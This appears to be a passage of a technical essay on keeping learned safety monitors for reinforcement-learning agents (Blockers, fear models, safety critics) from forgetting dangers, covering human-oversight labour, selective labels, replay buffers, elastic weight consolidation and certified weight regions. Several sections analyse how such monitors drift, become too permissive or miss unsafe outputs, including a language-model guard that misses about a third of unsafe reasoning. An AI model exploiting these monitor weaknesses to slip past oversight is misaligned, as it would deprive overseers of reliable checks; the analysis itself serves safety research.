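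By the same logic, an agent that learns from less data can increase the human time needed to train a Blocker, because the agent stops attempting catastrophes sooner. The best time to collect labels is early, while the agent is still incompetent. But some dangers appear only later. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every relevant room, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee it.

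The scheme still saves a lot of work when dangers do appear early. In Space Invaders, labelling about 40,000 frames took 4 hours, while the 2018 version of the paper estimates that supervising all 5 million training frames would have taken 125. (Simple division gives 500 hours. The lower figure fits if each label covers four frames, since the agent repeated every action for four frames.)

### Frozen and retrained Blockers

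Freezing the Blocker prevents it from forgetting, but the agent's behaviour keeps changing, and so do the states the Blocker has to classify. If a car learns to drive by day under human oversight and later starts driving at night, its Blocker has to classify scenes that no human labelled. The Road Runner failure shows that such a shift can undo most of the protection.

Retraining would let the Blocker learn about night driving but would also expose it to eviction, base-rate change and interference. Collecting new dangerous examples would take human time at the competent agent's rate, with ρ near 100,000. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders, who helped design the scheme, says that if new kinds of situation arise late in training, the human must either watch throughout or return whenever the system detects one. The second option depends on a novelty detector that makes no mistakes.

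People's decisions to intervene can also be hard to predict from earlier ones. *MILE* (2025) tested a new model of when people take over from a robot arm. The 10 participants intervened 30% to 40% of the time, and the model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the previous rounds did. This may be because old labels become less useful as the robot changes, but the new model may also have been better designed.

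### Judging imagined trajectories

One way to make a frozen Blocker more useful is to give it an easier task. A Blocker that scores only the next action may react too late for a car on ice, which has to brake long before it reaches an obstacle. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Before each real action, the system uses this model to simulate the current policy for several steps. The Blocker scores each simulated step, and if any score reaches the threshold, a planner searches for a safer sequence of actions and the system takes the first action in it.

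The Blocker then only has to recognise the catastrophe itself, because the dynamics model predicts whether the agent is heading for one. Labelling is also quick, because the overseer marks only contact with the obstacle. Each label took about a tenth of a second, and the labelling took roughly three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a simulated four-legged robot.

Xu and colleagues also tried to make sure the agent kept producing dangerous examples. During the oversight phase, they hid the environment's penalties for catastrophes, so the agent did not quickly learn to avoid obstacles, and they started some episodes near an obstacle. Both measures lower ρ in the labour formula.

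In PuckWorld, one of their tasks, a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the version with weak brakes, the puck travels at up to 0.025 units per step and can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from full speed takes about 12 steps and 0.16 units. Ten imagined steps at full speed cover 0.25 units, which leaves enough room to brake. By this calculation, seven would be just enough, which is consistent with the experiments, where extending the look-ahead makes little difference once it is long enough.

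Over five runs of each task, the new system caused almost no catastrophes in either version of PuckWorld. The older scheme, with the same Blocker and planner, worked well only in the version where the puck could stop at once. In the three robot tasks, the new system also prevented catastrophes that the older scheme could not. The paper shows these gains as curves without giving totals. The systems also differed in their penalties and exploration, so the look-ahead may not account for the whole improvement.

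The main advantage of imagined steps for an agent that forgets is that they follow its current policy. If a driving agent forgets how to brake for lorries, its imagined trajectories start ending in collisions and the warnings return immediately, without retraining the Blocker. But a fear model gives a score based on many past policies.

However, some of the risk of forgetting moves to the dynamics model, which continues to train on the agent's experience. After a million steps without a skid, it might predict that the brakes always work. This system stores safe and unsafe experience separately, which should reduce that risk.

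The system's way of combining predictions also favours misses over false alarms. It averages the scores from four Blockers and four dynamics models, and intervenes only if the average reaches 0.96 or, for the four-legged robot, 0.99. If a single dynamics model wrongly predicts that the puck will pass the obstacle safely, the average is at most about 0.75, so the system does not intervene. *Trial without Error* instead erred towards blocking too much.

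### Learning from one's own blocks

If an engineer keeps retraining a Blocker without a human, the easiest labels to get are the Blocker's own decisions, but training on them reinforces its errors. With the standard loss, each update moves an action's score towards its label. If the Blocker blocks actions that score above 0.1, it allows a dangerous action with a score of 0.05, labels it "safe", and scores it lower next time. It labels a harmless action with a score of 0.2 "dangerous", and that action's score rises towards 1.

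The engineer could instead use real outcomes to correct the Blocker. But then an accident would have to happen before the Blocker was corrected for allowing a dangerous action. A blocked action also has no outcome to show whether it would have been harmless.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, or one-sided feedback, and the usual example is a bank that finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show that the data the bank collects follow

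P(features, repayment | loan granted) ∝ P(repayment | features) × P(loan granted | features) × P(features)

With a fixed threshold, the middle factor is zero for everyone the bank refuses. If the bank wrongly refuses a whole group, its data contain nobody from that group, and a rule that keeps refusing them can still appear optimal. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that designers hope to improve. The gap therefore affects testing as well as training.

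Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the allowed range of parameters permits. Their example is easy to adapt to a Blocker. Each action has one feature, x, which is either 1 or −1. The Blocker estimates the probability that the action is safe as σ(θx), where θ lies between 0 and some maximum B, and allows the action if θx is at least 0. All actions are safe, and 90% of them have x = −1.

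A Blocker trained on every action would settle at θ = 0 and allow everything. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the Blocker allows only actions with x = 1. All of these are safe, so the largest possible θ, which is B, fits the observed data best. If B is 5, the Blocker then gives the remaining 90% of actions a 0.7% chance of being safe and blocks them all.

The Blocker in this example becomes too cautious because the allowed and blocked actions have opposite features. Images from the same camera usually share many features, so interference would probably make a Blocker retrained only on allowed actions gradually more permissive. Once a blocked action's score falls below the threshold, the agent can carry it out, and the resulting catastrophe provides the missing label. The Blocker would then repeat the cycle of learning and forgetting that it was meant to interrupt. No experiment described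 here has tested this prediction.

Even without interference, a wrong refusal can become permanent by bad luck. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) analyses a learner that refits its model to all the cases it has accepted so far. Suppose one kind of manoeuvre has nothing in common with the others, and its true value is 0.1 above the cutoff for acceptance. After 100 observations with noise of standard deviation 1, the learner's estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and a 16% chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the learner refuses the manoeuvre from then on and never collects the data that would change the estimate.

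### Ways to recover the missing labels

The standard remedy is to accept some cases that the model would refuse. Jiang and colleagues add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, so the learner tries any case that could plausibly be acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend making decisions partly at random, so that no type of applicant is always refused. A bank can afford a few bad loans, but a Blocker that followed the same advice would allow some actions because it was unsure whether they were catastrophic, whereas a low threshold is meant to block such actions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a similar conflict in medicine, where withholding a model's warnings for randomly chosen patients would allow accurate monitoring but might put those patients at risk.

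Valdrighi and colleagues offer a remedy that needs no risky trials. The system still observes the features of refused cases, so it can assign each one a range of plausible probabilities and train against a worst-case estimate of the loss. For a linear model of this kind, the distance between one retraining step and the step that full information would have produced is at most

(R / γ) × average of ( 1 if refused, 0 if accepted ) × ( width of the range )

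where R limits the size of the features and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. If a Blocker refuses 2% of actions and has no idea how dangerous they are, the average is 0.02. If an expert can narrow each range to a width of 0.1, it is 0.002. In a simulated lending problem, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, whose loss lacks the required shape, but the idea of keeping blocked actions in the training data with cautious labels could still be useful.

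A Blocker also has an advantage over a bank, because a person can judge a blocked action without anyone carrying it out. Reviewing the blocks takes little time. If the agent attempts a catastrophic action once per 100,000 frames, a million frames of Pong contain about 10 real attempts, plus any false alarms. But this review corrects only the false alarms. The missed dangers are among the allowed actions, and checking a million of those at 0.8 seconds each would take more than nine days.

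### Systems that retrain during use

Some recent robot systems do retrain the component that stands in for human judgment. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) retrains a classifier that decides whether a robot has completed its task. A frame counts as a success in the training data only if a human confirmed it, and all other frames count provisionally as failures. The classifier's own positive predictions never become positive labels, which removes one way it could reinforce its errors.

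The researchers changed the scene several times during training. In a task that involved pushing sweets, the retrained classifier's agreement with the human labels recovered to about 96%, while a frozen copy fell to about 46%. In a task that involved stowing a medicine box, the figures were 91% and 40%. Guessing would score 50%, so the frozen classifier had become no better than guessing. Each comparison comes from a single run and tests the classifier against the same kind of labels it was trained on, so it doesn't establish how often the classifier was actually right.

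A Blocker is unlikely to recover in the same way, because an improving robot produces more successes for a success classifier to learn from but fewer dangers for a Blocker. Missing labels also make a success classifier too cautious but a Blocker too permissive. If a human confirms only 70% of successes, the success classifier will give a definite success a score of about 0.7. A Blocker will underestimate danger by the same proportion if the human blocks only 70% of dangerous actions.

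One safeguard in *EvoHIL* may transfer better. The system adopts an update only if the new classifier scores above 92% on held-out examples of both classes, and it makes no update if either class is missing. A Blocker retrained on fresh data under this rule would stop updating when the dangerous examples ran out, before its ability to recognize danger declined much further.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a model to decide when to intervene in place of a human. The training gives low scores to actions that a human demonstrated, so its labels do not depend on accidents, and demonstrations of good behaviour remain available however safe the agent becomes. Interventions become rarer as the agent's actions approach the human's. However, the demonstrations may provide little information about how bad a particular departure from them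 would be.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) deals with one-sided feedback more directly. Its system learns when to leave a robot arm's policy in control and when to switch to one of two kinds of automatic help. If the system always helped, it would have no evidence of what the policy could now do alone, so it regularly withholds help for a short period. These periods grow longer after repeated good results and shorter after a safety failure.

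Across five tasks, a human had to control the robot for only 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on operator corrections. The average success rate also rose from 83.67% under HIL-SERL to 89.67%. Automatic help still controlled the robot for more than half of the steps. Every version of the system that could intervene also had unassisted periods, so the experiments do not show how much those periods contributed. A bank needs the kind of exploration that happens in unassisted periods, and the risk is acceptable here because a failure usually means a dropped ring or a badly folded towel, and a person is ready to take over.

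## Replay buffers that keep past failures

Once an agent has become safe, old failures are the easiest source of dangerous examples, because a designer only has to store them. Intrinsic fear keeps every danger state it finds and draws half of each training batch from them. Other systems discard old failures, on the grounds that a failure recorded under an early, poor policy can be misleading data for training a later one.

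### Four ways to store and draw experience

The simplest design is the standard first-in-first-out buffer. If training draws b random steps for each new one, it draws every stored step b times on average before that step leaves, whatever the buffer's size. A bigger buffer therefore doesn't replay a crash more often, but spreads the same number of replays over a longer period. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* gives the probability that training replays a new step within k steps of its arrival in a full buffer of m steps, if it draws one step at a time:

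1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

Over 10,000 steps, the probability is 63% for a buffer of 10,000 steps and 1% for a buffer of a million. The larger buffer protects the agent for longer but also delays learning from a failure.

A second design draws uniformly from the agent's whole history. If there is enough storage, it keeps every step. Otherwise, reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of m steps by admitting the t-th step with probability m/t and discarding a random stored step to make room. Suppose, as before, that one step in 166 is dangerous for the first 200,000 steps and one in 100,000 after that. A reservoir of a million steps then holds about 130 danger examples after 10 million steps and 22 after 100 million. A first-in-first-out buffer of the same size would hold 10. However, about 12 of the 22 come from early training, so they may include kinds of accident that the agent no longer has.

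Priority sampling usually still evicts the oldest steps first, but it draws steps with large prediction errors more often. A step's priority is normally recalculated only when that step is drawn, so a crash that the network predicted well the last time it was drawn keeps its low priority even if the network has since forgotten it.

The remaining design stores safe and dangerous steps in separate buffers and draws a fixed share of every batch from each buffer. The danger buffer usually evicts nothing. The table compares the designs after 100 million steps at the same rates.

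| Design | What it evicts | Danger examples held | Danger examples in batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out, a million steps | The oldest step | 10 | One in every 3,100 batches |
| Uniform sample of all history | Nothing | 2,200 | One in every 1,400 batches |
| Priority sampling, a million steps | The oldest step | 10 | One in every 31 batches, if danger has 100 times the usual priority |
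| Separate buffers, half and half | Nothing from the danger buffer | 2,200 | 16 in every batch |

Reserving a fixed share of each batch for danger examples leads to heavy repetition when there are few of them. With 120 danger examples and 16 in each batch, a million updates use each example about 133,000 times. The network may memorise those 120 cases without learning what makes them dangerous. *Learning from Failures* (2026) trains language models on a mixture of successful and failed attempts and adjusts the share of failures between set limits according to feedback. A designer could do the same for a danger model, raising the share of danger examples only when tests show that the model has begun to miss old dangers.

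### The receding-horizon safety critic

Ju and colleagues trained a safety critic for their four-legged robot using separate buffers for safe and unsafe states. The critic has a horizon of 25 control steps, or half a second. If the robot falls on step 200, roughly the last 25 states go into the unsafe buffer with the label 0, and the earlier ones go into the safe buffer with the label 1. In training, an unsafe state n steps before the fall has a weight of 0.95^n, so a state 20 steps before the fall counts a little over a third as much as the last one.

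Each batch takes 20% of its examples from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one. The weights reduce this imbalance, so the unsafe examples supply about 69% of the total weight if they cover the 25 steps evenly.

Ju and colleagues expect the unsafe buffer to prevent forgetting, reduce false negatives and help keep the critic calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. It is reasonable to expect fewer false negatives, but training on batches that are 80% dangerous should worsen calibration by making the critic overestimate danger.

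The appendix contains some signs of such overestimation. On flat ground with random pushes, the critic's warnings came an average of 30 steps before a failure, although its labels count a state as unsafe only within 25 steps of one. It missed 8% of unsafe episodes, compared with 17% for SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, but it raised false alarms in 7% of safe episodes, compared with under 2% for SafeFall. The sampling ratio may not be the cause, because the critic also combines five networks in a way that favours the most pessimistic. The figures also need some caution, because the paper reports an accuracy of only 62% for the same test, which is hard to reconcile with error rates below 10% on both kinds of episode.

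No experiment removes the unsafe buffer or changes the 80% share, so the robot's good results don't show that the unsafe buffer prevented any forgetting. The experiments instead vary the horizon between 1 and 50 steps and compare two kinds of critic and the two fall predictors. The main text gives 25 steps as the final choice of horizon, although the appendix lists a setting of 5. The paper doesn't give the buffer sizes.

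Xu and colleagues come slightly closer to testing whether separate buffers help. An agent with one ordinary buffer kept causing catastrophes even after its performance had levelled off. A version with the older blocking scheme and separate buffers caused far fewer, which the researchers credit to the separate buffers. But that version also had a Blocker and a planner to replace the blocked actions, and either could explain the difference.

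### What balanced sampling does to the score

Half-and-half batches inflate danger scores, as they do in intrinsic fear. A model trained on them gives a score of 0.9 to a state whose features are nine times as common among dangerous states as among safe ones. To recover the true odds of danger, a designer has to replace the base rate in the batches with the real one, using the relation derived earlier:

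true odds = score odds × ( true prior odds / training prior odds )

The training prior odds are 1. If the true base rate is one in 100,000, the corrected odds are 9 × 1 / 99,999, which is a probability of about 0.00009, or one in 11,000. With the 80% share that Ju and colleagues use, and ignoring their weights, the training prior odds would be 4, and the same score would correspond to a probability of about one in 44,000.

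The correction lowers the log-odds of every state by the same amount, 11.5 for half-and-half batches, so it never changes which of two states looks more dangerous. A filter doesn't need the correction if it picks the least dangerous of several actions, or if its designer has tuned its threshold by trial, as with the Atari Blockers.

The correction is necessary when the score is used as a probability, for example to calculate an expected cost that has to stay below a limit. It also changes how a designer should weight the penalty. With a weight of 10, a corrected score of 0.00009 subtracts only 0.0009 units of reward, too little to deter an agent. The weight would have to reflect the full harm of a catastrophe, perhaps 100,000 units, to give a penalty of 9.

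Thresholds are easy to misread for the same reason. To block only states with at least a 1% chance of danger, the filter would need a threshold of about 0.999. A lower threshold can stop many safe steps. At this base rate, a million steps include about 10 dangerous ones, so a filter that catches all 10 but also stops 1% of safe steps raises about 10,000 false alarms.

Xu and colleagues make the correction during training. They draw equally from the two buffers and weight each example by its natural frequency divided by its sampling frequency, a method called importance sampling. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a danger example would get a weight of 0.00002 and a safe one a weight of 2. On average, the danger examples together then have no more influence than they would without separate buffers, but that influence is spread steadily over training instead of coming in rare, large updates.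 This may suit the policy and dynamics model that Xu and colleagues train from these buffers. In a danger model, the weighting would again leave danger examples with too little influence, which is the problem the buffers were meant to fix. It seems better to train on balanced batches and correct the model's score afterward, only where a calculation needs it.

### The case for recent data

Some experiments suggest that old data can harm learning. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* trained small neural networks with buffers of different sizes. In a grid world, where the agent has to find the shortest way to a goal, the network learned nothing with a buffer of 100 steps, learned quickly with 10,000, and failed to find the best route with 100,000 or more. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game, 1,000 steps worked best and buffers of 100,000 or more failed. The paper suggests a trade-off in which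 a larger buffer supplies more varied but more outdated data. Adding the newest step to every batch recovered much of the lost performance in both tasks, though it made little difference in Pong.

*The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also found that too much or too little memory can slow learning. But these results may not hold for every algorithm. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* found that the effect of buffer size depends heavily on whether the agent uses n-step returns, targets that add up several actual rewards before relying on an estimate. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) describes large buffers as almost always the better choice in conventional reinforcement learning. All of these papers study agents rather than danger models.

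*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety critic to estimate the chance that an action will lead to failure, weighting a failure n steps later by 0.7^n. A filter rejects any action that scores 0.1 or more. An action certain to cause failure six steps later scores 0.12 and is rejected, but if the failure is seven steps away, the action scores 0.08 and passes.

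The policy learns from a large buffer, but the critic learns from a small one that holds only runs of the latest policy. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that data from all of training would make the critic too pessimistic. If an early policy took a cautious action and then did something reckless, the cautious action might look unsafe. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, training the critic on recent runs made falls less frequent on average and led to higher reward on a later, faster walking task.

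The argument is weaker for this critic because the researchers calculate its training targets using a next action drawn from the current policy, not the reckless action that an old policy took. The argument applies more strongly to a critic that labels states by what happened, such as Ju and colleagues' critic.

The method also avoids training the critic on a long run of safe behaviour, when relying on recent data would be most harmful because a small buffer would contain no examples of danger. During the critic's training, the agent deliberately chooses actions that score just below the rejection threshold, in an environment where failures are acceptable, so recent data still includes close calls and some failures. In the published algorithm, the critic then stops training before the agent starts its real task.

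### Discarding stale failures in a language model

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) applied the idea of fresh failures to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A separate guard model labels each token, or word fragment, of the reasoning as safe or unsafe. When it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the system cuts the reasoning at the first of them and stores the prompt and the reasoning up to that point. Later training starts the model from this unsafe beginning and rewards it for reaching a safe answer.

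Zhang and colleagues limit the buffer to 256 of these beginnings, enough for four batches, and discard the oldest first to avoid examples from outdated versions of the model. Training draws its prompts from the buffer and uses ordinary prompts only when the buffer is empty.

On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, one model gave safe answers 91% of the time when trained with *Self-ReSET* and 75% of the time with RECAP, which uses a fixed set of unsafe beginnings. The researchers generated those beginnings with the same model before its safety training, so the comparison is partly between fresh failures and stale ones. But RECAP's beginnings were also all about 500 tokens long and were used in half of its training examples, which may explain some of the gap. No experiment runs *Self-ReSET* with a buffer that keeps its old entries, so the benefit of discarding them is unproven.

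The buffer here trains the policy, a language model, while the guard model, which acts as the danger model, stays fixed. Discarding an old failure is therefore fairly safe, because if the policy relapses, the guard can flag the new failure and add it to the buffer. However, in a test on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, the guard missed about a third of the unsafe ones. If the danger model were itself trained on the buffer, there would be no fixed model to catch what it forgot.

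### When a stored failure stops being informative

For a policy, the answer can be quite precise. *Self-ReSET* makes 16 attempts from each unsafe beginning and learns from them only if some succeed and others fail. If the model recovers with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

This is almost 100% when p is 0.5, but only 15% when p is 0.99 and 1.6% when p is 0.999. Replaying a failure that the model has learned to handle takes computing time and rarely improves the model. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which trains language models against their own attacks, removes solved cases from its pool for a similar reason. It also avoids drawing only common failures, so that training still includes some rare ones.

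Removing solved cases from a danger model's buffer would be a mistake, because they correct the model when it begins to forget them. With the standard loss, a danger example that scores p affects the weights in proportion to 1 − p. At a score of 0.99, this factor is 0.01, so the example hardly affects training. If the score drifts down to 0.7, the factor rises to 0.3, which makes the effect 30 times as strong.

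A stored failure can harm a danger model's training when its label is no longer true. Some labels record an event, such as a car touching a bicycle, which stays true however well the car learns to drive. Other labels record what happened after a state, which depends on the policy that was in control. For example, a robot that has just learned to walk may fall after most stumbles, while a skilled one recovers from the same position.

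*SAC-Loco* (2025), which trains four-legged robots to yield to pushes, relabels the states that led to past falls. Whenever the robot falls, the system stores the last 151 observations. It trains a recovery policy starting from these states, then runs the policy from each one and labels the state by whether the robot recovered. The safety critic learns from the new labels, so it predicts whether the current recovery policy can recover from a state, rather than what an early policy happened to do there.

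A designer with a simulator could repeat the labelling whenever the policy changes, using one run per stored state, but nobody can put a real car back on a collision course. The new labels also stay correct only while the recovery policy works. If that policy forgets how to handle a certain stumble, the critic will keep scoring the stumble as safe until someone runs the labelling again.

If stale failures can't be relabelled, whether to keep them depends on which error is worse. Keeping them mostly makes a danger model too cautious, which reduces the agent's reward, while having too few failures makes it too permissive, which can lead to an accident. For serious catastrophes, this favours keeping the stale failures.

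### Two attempts that did not help

Replaying failures to the agent itself has worked poorly. Lipton and colleagues sampled catastrophic states more often when training the Q-network and saw no improvement. They don't report the sampling rate, so a different rate might have worked.

*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* used a different kind of replay in 2018. Its agent steered a simulated car to a target while another car moved at random. The agent earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 for a collision. If an episode ended in a negative reward, the system stored its starting state, and later episodes started from one of these states with a fixed probability. The agent thus repeated the approach to an accident under its current policy, rather than replaying the crash itself.

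The agent became more cautious and its value estimates changed noticeably, but its average reward did not improve. The paper calls its version naive and suggests a better one might help. One likely weakness is that the other car moves at random, so a start that once led to a crash may usually be harmless.

Average reward is also a poor measure of whether the agent became safer. An agent that reaches the target in 85% of episodes and crashes in 15% averages 0.7. An agent that reaches it in 75%, crashes in 5% and runs out of time in 20% has the same average but a third as many crashes. The paper doesn't report crash rates with and without the restarts, so it is unclear whether the extra caution prevented any crashes.

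### Why replay may help a danger model more than a value estimate

A state shortly before a crash is labelled 1 whatever the danger model currently predicts, so replaying that state always pushes its score up. A Q-learning target, by contrast, is the reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state. If that estimate has drifted upwards, replaying the old step trains the network towards the drifted value. Only the step that ends the episode has a target that doesn't depend on such an estimate.

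In Adventure Seeker, the game of the player on the hill, a player at position 0.95 who moves right and then turns back loses almost nothing. The correct values of "left" and "right" at 0.95 are therefore nearly equal, and a small error in the network can reverse their order. Replaying the fall many times corrects the estimate at the very edge but doesn't separate the two values at 0.95. A fear model has an easier task because it only has to distinguish states labelled 1 from states labelled 0. Its penalty of up to 40 then separates the values of the two actions, which the reward alone leaves nearly equal.

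Storing isolated failures can also distort value estimates. *Endpoint Replay* shows that a reduced buffer can leave next states "unanchored", so that their estimated values, and the targets computed from them, become inaccurate. A classifier trained on stored labels avoids this problem because it does not use the next state. The finding that n-step returns change the effect of buffer size is consistent with this explanation, because those returns rely more on recorded rewards and less on estimates.

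If this explanation is right, the advantage comes from training on recorded labels rather than from estimating danger. Srinivasan and colleagues' critic estimates danger, but its training targets include its own predictions, so old failures may help it less than they help a fear model. None of these experiments gave both kinds of model the same stored failures, which would test this directly.

### Testing for forgetting with held-out failures

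To measure how much a danger model has forgotten, the designer has to set aside some of the archived failures and never train the model on them. Failures in the training buffer are unsuitable because the model may have memorised them, and so may still score them correctly after it has lost the ability to recognise similar dangers.

If the model misses a share p of failures, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a perfect result on n failures shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below roughly 3/n. The Pong Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples for training. If it caught another 120 in a test, the designer could conclude only that its miss rate was below about 2.5%. At the Pong agent's rate of attempts, a 2.5% miss rate would mean about one catastrophe every 3,300 episodes. To bring the limit down to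 0.1%, the designer would need to test the Blocker on about 3,000 failures, and it would have to catch them all.

The failures also have to be independent. If 120 danger states come from the last five steps of 24 crashes, then n is closer to 24, and the limit is 12.5%. For the same reason, all the states from one crash should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the model could pass by recognising near-copies of its training examples.

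Detecting a change takes fewer examples, because the designer can score the same failures at every checkpoint. Suppose that between two checkpoints the model starts missing six failures it used to catch and doesn't start catching any it used to miss. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all six being new misses would be 1 in 64. Recording the scores themselves gives an earlier warning. With a threshold of 0.5, a failure whose score drops from 0.99 to 0.6 still counts as caught, but in log-odds the score has moved more than 90% of the way to the threshold.

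The limit of 3/n applies only to dangers like those in the archive, so it doesn't cover kinds of accident that the agent has never had. It also holds only if the test has not influenced training. A designer who repeatedly picks the checkpoint that does best on the held-out failures gradually fits the model to them, and will need new failures for an unbiased test.

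## Other ways to retain or renew knowledge of danger

A danger buffer keeps old failures in the training data. If there are too few old failures, or they no longer match what the agent does, a designer can protect the weights that already encode the danger or produce new examples of danger without real harm.

### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that reduced forgetting in GAN discriminators, in 2017. With its penalty for changing important weights, the loss becomes

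L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the loss on the current data, θ*_i is the value of weight i after the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how important the weight was. To calculate it, the designer samples old examples, finds how steeply the log-probability of each answer changes with the weight, and averages the squares of those slopes.

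In the toy danger model described earlier, with a score of σ(8 × closeness − 4), unprotected training on clear roads lowered the score at the bumper from 0.98 to 0.5, and more training would lower it further. If λ × F is 0.01 for both weights, the constant term stops at about −4.8, where the penalty balances the pull of the safe examples, and the score at the bumper settles at 0.96. Safe examples from moderate traffic pull harder, so the score settles at 0.79.

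EWC needs old examples only once, to calculate F. If the designer samples them from a safe agent's logs, F will mostly identify the weights that matter for safe driving. A sample of past failures is better, though F can still understate the importance of weights behind lessons the model has learned well. For a danger state with a score of p and a recorded label of 1, the squared slope is proportional to (1 − p)², which is only 0.0004 at a score of 0.98. Drawing the labels from the model's own predictions instead gives p(1 − p) on average, or about 0.02 at the same score, about 50 times as much.

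EWC's penalty also treats each weight separately, while Störk's exact formula for forgetting includes how weights act together. If 100 weights contribute equally to a danger score and all drift in the same direction, their effects add up, and the penalty reflects only a hundredth of the resulting forgetting.

### Safe EWC and the 2026 benchmarks

Coursey and colleagues tested EWC on agents that must also obey a safety rule. They built three benchmarks:

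- In Damaged HalfCheetah, the running robot loses its front or back leg and later regains it, with a change every million steps.
- Damaged Ant does the same with a four-legged robot that loses two legs at a time and has a speed limit of 2.6222 metres per second.
- In Safe Continual World, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

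The researchers compared eight algorithms over five training runs each. They measured final reward (or success rate for the arm), the total cost per visit to a task, and how much performance an agent had lost when it returned to a task.

Their main proposal, Safe EWC, trains with PPO, adds the EWC penalty, and subtracts five times the cost from the reward at every step. Another variant, CF-EWC, leaves the reward unchanged and reduces the importance of weights used in steps that incur a cost, so that the agent is freer to change them.

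| Damaged HalfCheetah | Final reward | Share of performance lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 |
| CPO, a constrained method | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Safe EWC cut the cost by 95%, but EWC alone cut it by 13%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the cost penalty. No experiment combines that penalty with plain PPO, so it is unclear how much EWC adds.

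EWC preserves whatever the agent has learned, whether or not it is safe. On the Ant, adding it to PPO raised the total cost from 9,181 to 11,062, perhaps because the robot better retained its ability to run fast. In both running tasks, forgetting can lower the cost, because a robot that forgets how to run also stops speeding. In the driving example, by contrast, forgetting causes crashes.

CF-EWC barely changed the cost on HalfCheetah. Its weighting would also be wrong for a danger model, because it gives the least protection to what the network learned from the highest-cost examples, and such a model most needs to remember those.

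The researchers also tried adding five times the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The reported results are identical to those of PPO with EWC. The researchers suggest that the penalty was too weak, but a simpler explanation is that a recorded cost does not change when the weights do, so adding it to the loss has no effect on training.

### Violations when the task changes

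The safety rule in Safe Continual World never changes, yet violations by CPO rose sharply when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again the second time it reached the button task. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes. The first spike is weak evidence for this because the arm had never pushed the button before and had to learn a new way round the mug. It had already practised that movement by the time of the second spike, which is therefore stronger evidence.

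Safe EWC avoided these spikes but succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 89% for PPO and 85% for CPO. An arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug on the way. PPO with EWC succeeded 88% of the time, so the cost penalty probably caused Safe EWC's failures. The researchers used the same weight of 5 in every benchmark, although the costs have different scales. Speeding reduces the HalfCheetah's reward by 5 per step, whereas a mug lying flat reduces the arm's by 450. A smaller weight might have given a better balance.

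The simulator calculates every cost in these benchmarks, so the cost signal cannot fade. The study is therefore evidence about how agents forget, and only indirect evidence about danger models. It also assumes that the agent knows when each task ends, which is when EWC calculates F. A driving agent that gradually stops crashing has no such boundary, so the designer would have to choose when to calculate F, preferably while the danger model still recognises a wide range of failures.

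### Keeping weights inside a certified region

EWC penalizes changes to weights, but a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. It finds a range for each weight so that any combination of weights within those ranges gives a safe policy on the original task. Later training can use any gradient-based algorithm, but after each update the method moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end. If a weight started at 0.80 and may move by up to 0.05, an update to 0.90 becomes 0.85.

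The designer must first supply a function that marks each action in each state as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state on the next step. The policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists.

To certify a region, the method checks the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, this total must exceed M / (1 + M), which ensures that at least one safe action has a probability above 1 / (1 + M) and all the unsafe actions together have less. With three safe moves out of four, for example, the threshold is 0.75, so at least one safe move has a probability above 0.25 and the unsafe move has less. Interval bound propagation carries the range of every weight through the network, layer by layer, to compute a lower bound on the total for any combination of weights in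 the region. The method makes the region as large as it can while keeping this bound above the threshold.

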